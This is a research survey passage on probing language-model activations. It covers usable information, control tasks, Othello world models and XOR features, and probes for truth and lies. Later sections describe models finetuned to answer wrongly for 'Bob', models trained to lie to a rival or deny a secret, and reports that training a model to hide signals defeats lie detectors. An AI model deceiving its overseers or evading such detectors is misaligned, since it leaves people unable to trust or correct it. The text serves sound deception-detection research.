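A third approach changes the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a reader who may use only certain rules for turning an observation x into probabilities for the possible answers y. The set of allowed rules is V. It might contain all linear probes, or all networks of some size. The reader's remaining uncertainty is

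H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule f in V achieves

where f[x](y) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct answer. Giving it a probability of one half leaves 1 bit, and giving it certainty leaves none. Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader gets to see X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V, the set of rules a reader can apply, contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, processing X can increase it. Applying a rule f to a processed version t(X) is the same as applying t and then f to X. An unrestricted reader could already do this, so it gains nothing from receiving t(X). A restricted reader may have no rule in V that includes t, so it can gain from having t already computed. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. To a reader with unlimited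 computation, the encrypted and plain versions carry the same information about the message's topic, but an ordinary reader gets almost none from the encrypted one.

Suppose a target model's activations at a verb encode whether the subject is plural and whether the verb is plural, and a linear probe must predict whether the sentence has an agreement error, as in "the dogs barks". If all four combinations are equally common, the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The probe has to give a plural subject a fixed weight towards or away from "error", which is right for one kind of verb and wrong for the other. It can do no better than assigning each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the model compares the two facts itself and stores the result, the same probe can recover the whole bit, although the Shannon information is 1 bit in both cases.

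*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) answers the objection that activations never contain more information than the sentence by arguing that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. It measures how much usable information a layer adds to a baseline by comparing a probe trained on the baseline alone with one trained on the baseline and the layer together. This partly explains a puzzle from the control-task experiments, where ELMo's first contextual layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Subtracting the word vectors' score from each layer's gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Letting the probe see the word vectors as well gives 0.22 and 0.20. The gap shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the second layer's apparent loss was information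 about the word itself, which the probe could get from the word vectors.

Pimentel later adopted a related view in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), which defines information by what a learner can extract after a limited number of examples. Under this definition, processing can help and extra data can mislead. With very few examples, BERT's long vectors gave their learner less information than a simple baseline that ignores them. With unlimited examples, their measure becomes Shannon information if the learner's rules can express the truth, and usable information otherwise.

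Usable information is an average, so it can hide the failures of a reporter that is honest except in a few crucial cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single examples, which can be negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. A reporter that failed only on ARC's careful robber could score very well on average but have a negative value on that video.

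### One extra step

The agreement question also shows how each measure treats a reporter that can do one step of inference itself. A reporter needs only two hidden units to work out whether the two facts match. The table below compares a target model that stores only the two facts with one that also stores the answer. The message lengths assume 1,000 labels and 10 bits per probe parameter.

| Measure | Model stores the two facts | Model also stores the comparison |
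|---|---|---|
| Shannon information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Selectivity of a probe with two hidden units | about 50 points | about 50 points |
| Message length | 90 bits | 40 bits |
| Best accuracy, linear probe | 75% | 100% |
| Best accuracy, two hidden units | 100% | 100% |
| Usable information, linear probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Usable information, two hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Selectivity doesn't detect the inference that the probe does itself. The probe gets all of the real task right by working out the answer from the two facts, but it gets only about half of the control task right, because the facts don't help it guess a random label for each verb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI models, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but here they encode only the two facts. Control tasks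 detect a probe that memorizes, and a probe can learn a general rule with very little memorizing.

Message length does increase with the step, because the probe with two hidden units takes nine numbers to describe and the linear one four. But the difference is 50 bits, which would be hard to notice in a real experiment. Voita and Titov's two contextual ELMo layers, for example, differ by about 18,000 bits on the real tags. Message length also depends on how long a rule is, not how long it takes to run, so a reporter that can run programs could factor 3233 with only a few more lines. ARC's time penalty, by contrast, would count the time spent searching for the factors. Limiting the number of examples is no better than measuring message length, since the agreement rule has only four cases to learn.

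The accuracy curve and usable information give the right result, provided researchers also try a probe too weak to take the inference step. The 1 bit gained by going from linear probes to probes with two hidden units is then the reporter's contribution. But this requires deciding beforehand which steps count as reading. ARC's direct translator loops over a list of positions, which a linear probe can't do, and a model may hold a conclusion it did reach in a form that needs some decoding. If only what a linear probe can do counted as reading, both cases would look like inference by the reporter.

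Conditional probing has the opposite difficulty. If the sentence shows both facts plainly, a reader with two hidden units can get the full bit from the sentence alone, so the activations add nothing, even if the model also made the comparison. The more a reporter can work out from the input, the less we can learn from its success about whether the predictor had worked it out first. With an unrestricted reporter, this becomes the data processing argument again.

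### Controls on current language models

Researchers still use these controls, and they catch errors. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a part-of-speech control task following Hewitt and Liang, so that a probe can't get credit for memorizing that "walk" is usually a verb. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task. It trained probes with 1,024 hidden units on six language models. For a task about the colours of objects, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in every model. The control probes did at least as well, scoring 88.2% on one Llama model where the real probe scored 82.4%, so the study rejected all six results. On a task of naming the category a word belongs to, real probes on two Gemma models scored at least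 93% and control probes at most 20%. This rules out memorization as the explanation, though a probe of that size might still be computing some categories itself.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity as language models train and shows that the choice of control matters a good deal. Selectivity is negative for two properties of sentence structure, because recognising a word is easier than working out its place in the sentence, but it rises steadily during training. For tasks about short word sequences, the control score is below zero because the test sequences never appear in the training set, so selectivity is higher than the real probe's score. A selectivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the probe and control scores.

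Other studies use controls other than a random tag per word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying them into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying activations from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, on average by 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a control classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the input text. This comes closer to testing whether a reporter needs the model at all, but such a classifier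 is much weaker at reading text than a language model would be.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, argues that control tasks don't fit its setting and instead uses a single linear layer as its probe. A simple probe limits memorizing, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right.

Control tasks are harder to interpret when the reporter is itself a language model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers replaced the separate classifier with a prompted language model, which got 74.48% of random part-of-speech tags right, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe they tried, although their other tests suggested that the prompted model learned the least itself. They questioned the assumption behind the control, that success on random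 tags can come only from the probe. A pretrained language model already has detailed representations of individual words, which make it easy to attach even arbitrary labels to them.

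## Linear and nonlinear probes of an Othello model

Many researchers try to stop a probe from doing its own inference by allowing it only a weighted sum. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of whether models track directions and angles, gives the usual reason, that a nonlinear probe might solve the task independently. In ELK, this rule would require every reporter to be linear. A model of the board game Othello is a good test of the rule because a short program can compute the true board state after any series of moves.

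In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs that may have changed colour several times since being placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. The network received only the names of squares, not the rules, the board or the colours of the discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not have done this by memorizing games, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training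 data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Always predicting "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. The table gives error rates for a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer, on the trained network and on a copy with random weights.

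| Probe | Network | Error after layer 1 (%) | After layer 4 (%) | After layer 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| Linear | Trained | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| One hidden layer | Untrained | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| One hidden layer | Trained | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Linear probes alone would have suggested that the network had learned very little about the board, since training the network never lowered their error by more than 7.4 points. The probe with a hidden layer was almost perfectly accurate, but it might have been working out the board by itself. Its poor results on the untrained network count against this, because even a random network preserves some information about the moves. They don't rule it out, though, since a trained network might pass on the moves in a more convenient form without ever computing the board. Accuracy also rose as the researchers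 added hidden units, which fits either explanation.

So they picked a square and used gradient descent to adjust the network's activations, from the fourth layer onwards, until the probe reported a different colour there. Then they let the network predict the next move. If N moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones it had missed. Over 1,000 positions the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Interventions like this are not conclusive, because untrained networks can pass some causal tests, but these results would be hard to explain if the probe had found something unrelated to the network's predictions. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially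 nonlinear way.

### Mine or yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and changed only the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer (%) |
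|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

The linear probe with the new labels was more accurate than the nonlinear probe with the old ones at every layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found accuracies of up to 99.5% for "mine" and "yours", and a linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer Othello network.

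The new labels suit the game better because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the network needs to track only which discs the next player owns. "Mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's. A linear probe for colour has to give "mine" the same weight towards "black" on every turn, so it gets a disc's colour right only about half the time. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get roughly 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76% right, which is close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. A linear probe trained only on black's turns shouldn't have this problem, but a researcher would have to know to separate the turns.

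A disc is black if either it is black's turn or the disc belongs to the opponent, but not both. This combination is called exclusive-or, or XOR. The agreement question in the previous section has the same form, because there is an error when exactly one of the subject and the verb is plural. The nonlinear Othello probe almost certainly computed an XOR. The network did not need this step, but the result was a correct translation into the terms people had asked about. ARC's direct translator would have done the same.

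A linear restriction can therefore miss knowledge when we describe that knowledge in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a model, and they give an example from physics. Suppose a model computes gravity with Newton's law, which uses the square of the distance between two objects, and one of its units holds that square. A linear probe could recover the squared distance exactly but would be somewhat wrong about the distance itself, so it isn't obvious whether this model represents distance linearly.

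*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) compares linear and nonlinear probes for the positions of objects and still treats a significant gap between them as a sign of nonlinear representation. The Othello case undermines that inference, because its gap of about 24 points disappeared when the labels changed. With a board game, researchers can try a few sets of labels until one works. In ARC's vault, people would need to guess the predictor's own concepts for robbers and cameras before they could use a linear reporter, and if they guessed wrong, the result would look the same as if the predictor didn't know.

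The linear result also made interventions much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' method and far below the 2.72 with no intervention. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. This is a strong practical argument for linear probes, whether or not nonlinear probes compute the board state themselves.

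But the network doesn't always rely on its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest the network has simpler ways of choosing moves when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the network seems to use several methods at once. A reporter that reads the board accurately may therefore not fully explain why the network predicted a move.

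Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended the basic finding to other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### How a weighted sum can finish a calculation

Othello shows that a linear probe can miss something the model uses. A linear probe can also find something the model has no use for. Take two bits a and b, each 0 or 1. No weighted sum of a and b alone gives their XOR. But suppose the network has a unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Networks contain many units of this form, which take a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. Then:

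XOR = a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

| a | b | a + b | max(0, a + b − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This unit might be useful to a language model. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) gives the example of a model that tracks whether a person's first name is Michael and whether their last name is Jordan, then combines the two to recognise Michael Jordan. As a side effect, a linear probe could detect people who have exactly one of these names, a category that is probably of no use to the model.

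The same unit makes every other yes-or-no function of the two bits linearly readable. If f(a, b) is the answer we want, it equals

f(0,0) + [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]·a + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]·b + [f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)]·(a AND b)

which is a weighted sum once the network has computed a AND b. The unit doesn't even have to compute AND. A commenter on Marks's post pointed out that any function of a and b would do, as long as it isn't already a weighted sum of them. For example, XOR is also 2·(a OR b) − a − b.

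This weakens the test from the previous section, which compared linear probes with slightly larger ones to isolate the reporter's own contribution. Suppose a model stores whether the subject is plural, whether the verb is plural, and, for some unrelated purpose, whether both are. A linear probe can then determine perfectly whether the subject and verb agree, so the usable information for linear probes is the full 1 bit. But the model never checked agreement. The probe finished that calculation itself, using very little computation.

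The activations alone can't show whether the model stores the AND or the XOR of a and b. Any weighted sum of a, b and their AND is also a weighted sum of a, b and their XOR, so the same activations fit both descriptions. Only the way the rest of the network uses the activations could favour one description.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found this kind of side effect in networks trained from scratch. The networks took 100 bits, three of which were 1 at a time, and had to make the AND of every pair readable by a weighted sum. With 4,950 pairs and only 1,000 units, they couldn't use a separate unit for each pair. Each unit instead gave every input a weight of around 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random, and contributed to every answer. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups, with the positive weight on both inputs, only the first, only the second, or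 neither. Newgas shows that weighted sums of these groups can produce any function of the two bits.

In his simplified example, which ignores noise from other inputs, the AND takes coefficients of 4 and −4. The XOR is (first only + second only − 2 × neither) ÷ 0.15, so its coefficients reach about 13 in magnitude. Larger coefficients amplify noise, so a probe could read the XOR, but less reliably than the AND.

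### Exclusive-or in language models

Marks found something similar in real language models. Rohin Shah, who had worked on a Google DeepMind study of probing, had suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features even without an obvious reason to. Marks thought this very implausible and set out to refute it.

Marks took statements about which country a city is in, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He ran these through LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, and trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the data. The probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect, with nearly perfect accuracy, whether exactly one of these was true. It's hard to see what use this would be to the model. Marks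 got similar results with random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

One of several explanations he considered is that networks are so large that almost any combination will be readable by chance. To test this, he shuffled the model's weights, keeping their overall statistics but destroying what the model had learned. Linear probes could still detect the individual words, but their accuracy on the XOR didn't exceed the 75% that a probe can get by detecting whether at least one word is present. Another commenter passed artificial data through random networks and found that the XOR became readable only if the input repeated each feature many times. So chance alone doesn't seem to explain Marks's result, though it may contribute in models that store the same information in many places.

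Marks gave the most weight to an explanation that resembles the Michael Jordan example. A trained model computes a huge number of useful features, and many may correlate slightly with both bits being 1. A probe could add up these weak signals to get the XOR. Marks wasn't very satisfied with this, because nearly perfect accuracy would require a lot of such features or very clean ones. A commenter proposed that features interfere, so that the model computes one slightly differently when the other is present and a probe can detect the difference. Somebody else suggested that early layers compute many combinations in advance because they lack the information that determines which ones later layers will use. These explanations are compatible, and Shah expected some XORs to be useful and the rest accidental.

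It is unclear how general the effect is. One commenter used a different model, combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. Another tested Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and got above 75% only in the last layer at training step 16,000.

If the effect is common, a truth probe can fail in a new way. Suppose a is "this statement is true" and b is a property that is 0 throughout the training data. Then a and a XOR b are identical in training, and a probe will tend to use both. When b becomes 1, the XOR gives the opposite answer. How much this hurts the probe depends on how prominent each feature is. If activations vary equally along both directions, the two signals cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If they vary twice as much along the truth direction, the probe's score for a true statement falls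 from 5 (2² + 1) to 3 (2² − 1), which is still on the correct side.

Marks found some evidence that XORs are less prominent. He sorted the directions in activation space by how much the activations varied along them. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third, while their XOR began to show up only from about the sixth. A truth probe he trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on ordinary statements transferred less well to negated ones.

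ELK depends heavily on this kind of transfer, because a reporter's training data contains no questions that are hard to check. A reporter that read the direction for "true XOR hard to check" would answer perfectly throughout training and wrongly on every question people needed it for. The experiments don't show that language models have a prominent direction like this, but restricting the reporter to be linear wouldn't rule it out.

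### What remains of the rule

The case for linear reporters is still fairly good for simple properties. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* tried nonlinear probes and got higher accuracy but the same conclusions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured probe selectivity in modern language models, but only for two properties of single words, the dictionary form and the grammatical ending. For English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, probes with a hidden layer were rarely more selective than linear ones and often less so. Turkish was the exception in several families of models.

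What a weighted sum can extract also matters for a theoretical reason, since units in later layers take weighted sums too. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that researchers often conflate: that a model stores features as directions, and that later layers can recover them linearly. It finds that, under certain assumptions about how rarely features are active, one layer can hold exponentially more features than it has units, in a form that the next layer can easily use. Linear access is therefore a reasonable test of what is available to the rest of the network. But the Othello network could presumably use both whose turn it was and who owned each disc, and a linear probe still could not recover their combination.

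Models also store some knowledge nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong claim that all features are linear from the weak claim that some are, and collects counterexamples to the strong one. Language models represent days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks represent a word's position in a sequence with concentric shapes. A straight line cuts the circle into two unbroken stretches, so a linear probe within that plane could separate the weekend from the other days but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. It also couldn't separate an inner ring from an outer one. The survey also warns that evidence for one linear feature doesn't justify the same claim about another.

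*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts that researchers need nonlinear probes and considers which kinds they can justify. It argues that a good family of probes should not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because two networks can do the same computation with different internal coordinates. This criterion is more useful than a blanket ban on nonlinearity, but it can't alone separate translation from inference. The same XOR probe would be translating when applied to the Othello network, but inferring when applied to a model that never checked agreement.

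Another approach keeps the linear probe but requires more than accuracy. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove that a large enough set of random features lets a linear probe recover almost any smooth quantity. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe on a random network recovered them almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. They therefore also test how well the variables predict the activations. At a width of 1,024, the variables explained 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% without that penalty, and only about 20% in a random network. The linear probe was close to perfect on all three. Their other tests check whether the variables account for the directions of greatest variation and whether a probe still works under new conditions.

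Kutluozen and colleagues applied these tests to vision models, which scored between the random network and the ideal one. A random network is unlikely to explain the Othello results, because linear probes did badly on the untrained Othello network. For XORs, a test of how much of the variation a feature explains is more relevant, since an accidental combination should explain little. But a predictor may track thousands of facts, and the one about the robber could also explain only a tiny share of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues also note that a low score rules out only their strict kind of linear representation. A model that faithfully stored a variable along a curve would also score low.

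## Linear probes on language models trained to answer wrongly

The Othello network's predictions agreed with the board it represented, but ELK is mostly about models whose output differs from what they know. Mallen and colleagues built such models by finetuning eight open language models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They finetuned a separate copy of each model on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice", but when the prompt contains "Bob", it answers by a rule that often gives the wrong answer.

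The rules produce mistakes a person could plausibly make. On the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 7 = 29. He says a city is in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero. He calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. The other datasets cover subtraction, multiplication, modular addition, squaring, capitals, city populations, book authors, science questions and whether one sentence implies another.

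Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty. Questions about small cities are harder than questions about large ones, and arithmetic gets harder as the numbers grow. For the science, review and implication questions, the researchers measured difficulty by how badly a range of Pythia language models did. The easiest quarter of each dataset counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. In the main experiment, a probe trains on Alice's easy questions and must then answer Bob's hard ones correctly. This resembles ARC's situation, in which people can check only simple cases and the model may be truthful only on those.

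### How much the probes recovered

Each of the seven probes is linear and reads a single layer. Three read the activations at the end of the prompt. The other four use contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question, one followed by the "true" answer and the other by the "false" one. Two of these, contrast-consistent search (CCS) and a related method called CRC, need labels only to determine which end of the direction they find means "true".

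The researchers scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts each probe recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts sets the floor, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's prompts sets the ceiling.

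| Probe | Alice to Bob, all questions (%) | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 |
| Difference in means | 76 | 69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73 | 60 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 89 | 75 |
| Difference in means, contrast pairs | 85 | 72 |
| CCS | 66 | 54 |
| CRC | 66 | 54 |

On Bob's hard questions, the best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. The activations contained most of the information needed to close the remaining gap, since a probe trained on Bob's own prompts with the correct answers scored almost as well as the ceiling. In a real case, people wouldn't have those answers and would have to train on Alice's easy questions, which accounts for most of the shortfall.

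Results also varied widely by topic. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres but 40% for science questions. For capitals and book authors the percentages are meaningless, because finetuning barely taught the models Bob's mistakes and there was almost no gap to recover. Varying the phrasing of the questions for Mistral 7B lowered the average over all methods from 63% to 41%, but lowered the best probe's result only from 87% to 83%.

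Early layers held little information about the answer, and probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted what the model was about to say instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe, on the training distribution, got at least 95% of the way from chance to the best layer's score. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

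Training on easy questions also works in less adversarial settings. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that models of up to 70 billion parameters often did about as well on hard questions after training on easy ones as after training on hard ones. The result held for linear classifiers, examples in the prompt and finetuning. But the paper did not use models trained to give wrong answers in some contexts, so it did not test whether probes would track the truth or such a model's output.

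### Why a linear probe's success suggests reading

A linear probe can't check a sum by itself. Suppose the activations hold the three numbers in "12 + 7 = 19" and no other useful information. A weighted sum can subtract the two addends from the claimed result, which gives 0 here, 10 for "12 + 7 = 29" and −5 for "12 + 7 = 14". The correct claim lies between the two wrong ones, so a single cutoff can't separate it from both. If a linear probe succeeds, the model must have done at least part of the comparison. The probe could still do the last step, such as adding separate signals for "too high" and "too low", but this is a very small contribution.

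On geography questions, the probe could do a little more of the inference itself. If the model represents a city's latitude, the probe needs only to compare it with zero, much like comparing the van's position with the bridge's. But the probe has to get the city's location from the model. It was trained on large cities and tested on small ones, so it couldn't have memorized the answers.

The hemisphere questions also show how this experiment differs from ARC's standard. Bob's answer depends only on longitude, so on Bob's prompts the model's loss would be the same if the city were south of the equator. The model seems to represent the correct answer anyway, perhaps because it needs that answer for Alice's prompts. Under ARC's informal signs of knowledge, a reporter that got this question wrong would not clearly have failed. On the addition questions, by contrast, Bob's rule requires the correct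 sum.

### Labels, wording and Alice's opinion

Even a probe with little capacity may learn to predict the model's output instead of the truth. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so both kinds of probe fit the training data. Mallen and colleagues pointed out this problem themselves, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) measured how severe it can be. In its game, the prompt states a secret bit, and reward training teaches the model to report the bit truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite.

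In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones at the final layer, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret bit was still present in them. The ally-only probe had learned to predict the required answer instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that were both perfect on ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

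Training on mixed data requires correct labels for the cases in which the model deceives, so it doesn't solve ELK. The mixed probe also had about twice as many examples. Since the bit appears in the prompt, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input rather than anything the model worked out. None of Jayabahu's models deceived reliably when they had to infer the bit, so the game can't yet test that harder case.

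Probes trained without labels have a different weakness, which is that they can learn a prominent feature other than the correct answer. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) added "Alice thinks it's positive" or "Alice thinks it's negative" at random to questions about reviews. CCS then learned Alice's opinion, the more prominent feature, instead of the review's sentiment. Sometimes it also learned the opinion of a character who only implied one. This may be why CCS and CRC did worse on the quirky models when they trained on all the data, including Bob's, recovering only 15% and 36% of the gap.

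Wording can mislead in either direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on the words and short phrases in statements that one number is larger than another. It was wrong on every statement that one number is smaller than another. On the same test, the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 got 7% right on Llama-2-13B and 55% on Llama-2-70B. The 7% is close to what wording alone would produce, while the 55% is far above it, even though it looks like guessing. Accuracy also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

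Comparing possible answers to the same question can make a probe less dependent on the model's output. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, takes the activations at each option of a multiple-choice question and finds the direction that separates the correct option from the others, using questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. When eight models were told to conceal answers, this method picked the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions whose answers they didn't know. An ordinary yes-or-no probe had scored 0.985, but it fell to chance in a test that separated the model's belief from its output. Dingeto also found that training a model to hide the signal could defeat the method.

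### Transfer between datasets and models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether a model has one direction for truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on several question-answering datasets and found that most of their directions had little similarity. A probe trained on one dataset worked on another only if the directions for the two datasets were similar. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for plain statements and the more general truth direction were more alike in more capable models.

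Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds, such as definitions, facts about fiction and moral judgments. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to please a user or when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person, so that true statements went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all of these together did well on all of them, which shows that a general direction existed but that training on one kind of truth did not find it.

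The model may not use this general direction. Pushing the activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. A reporter could therefore answer correctly everywhere by reading a direction that has little influence on what the model says. For ARC, this would be weaker evidence of knowledge than a direction that lowered the loss.

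*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the system prompt used to build them explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the choice of layer or training data. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, but probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline on artificial data.

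Researchers normally can't move a probe's weights from one model to another, because the two models' activations have different meanings, but they can reuse the training recipe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie. They trained three of the detectors anew for each model, and for the fourth they prompted another language model to judge the target's answers and written reasoning. All four tended to do better on more capable models, but the results differed for models finetuned to have a secret and deny it. One such model reasons that the user is female, uses this to translate into French and then says it has no information about the user's gender.

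| Detector | Prompted to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on a follow-up question, "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These scores average the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.50. The language model judge scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the secret, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning. They also replicated an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%, and found that correcting an error in its threshold reduced the share caught to 73.2%.

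It can be unclear whether a test model is lying, because it may have learned to give a false answer without believing a different one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. This is less of a problem for quirky models, because the probe's target is the correct answer, which doesn't depend on whether the model is lying.

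Another approach to quirky models is to detect anomalies instead of asking for the answer. Mallen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual outputs, which separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95 for the best probes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found that this kind of method worked well on arithmetic but had mixed results on other datasets, and that it did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable Mistral 7B.

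### Larger probes and a language model on the same denials

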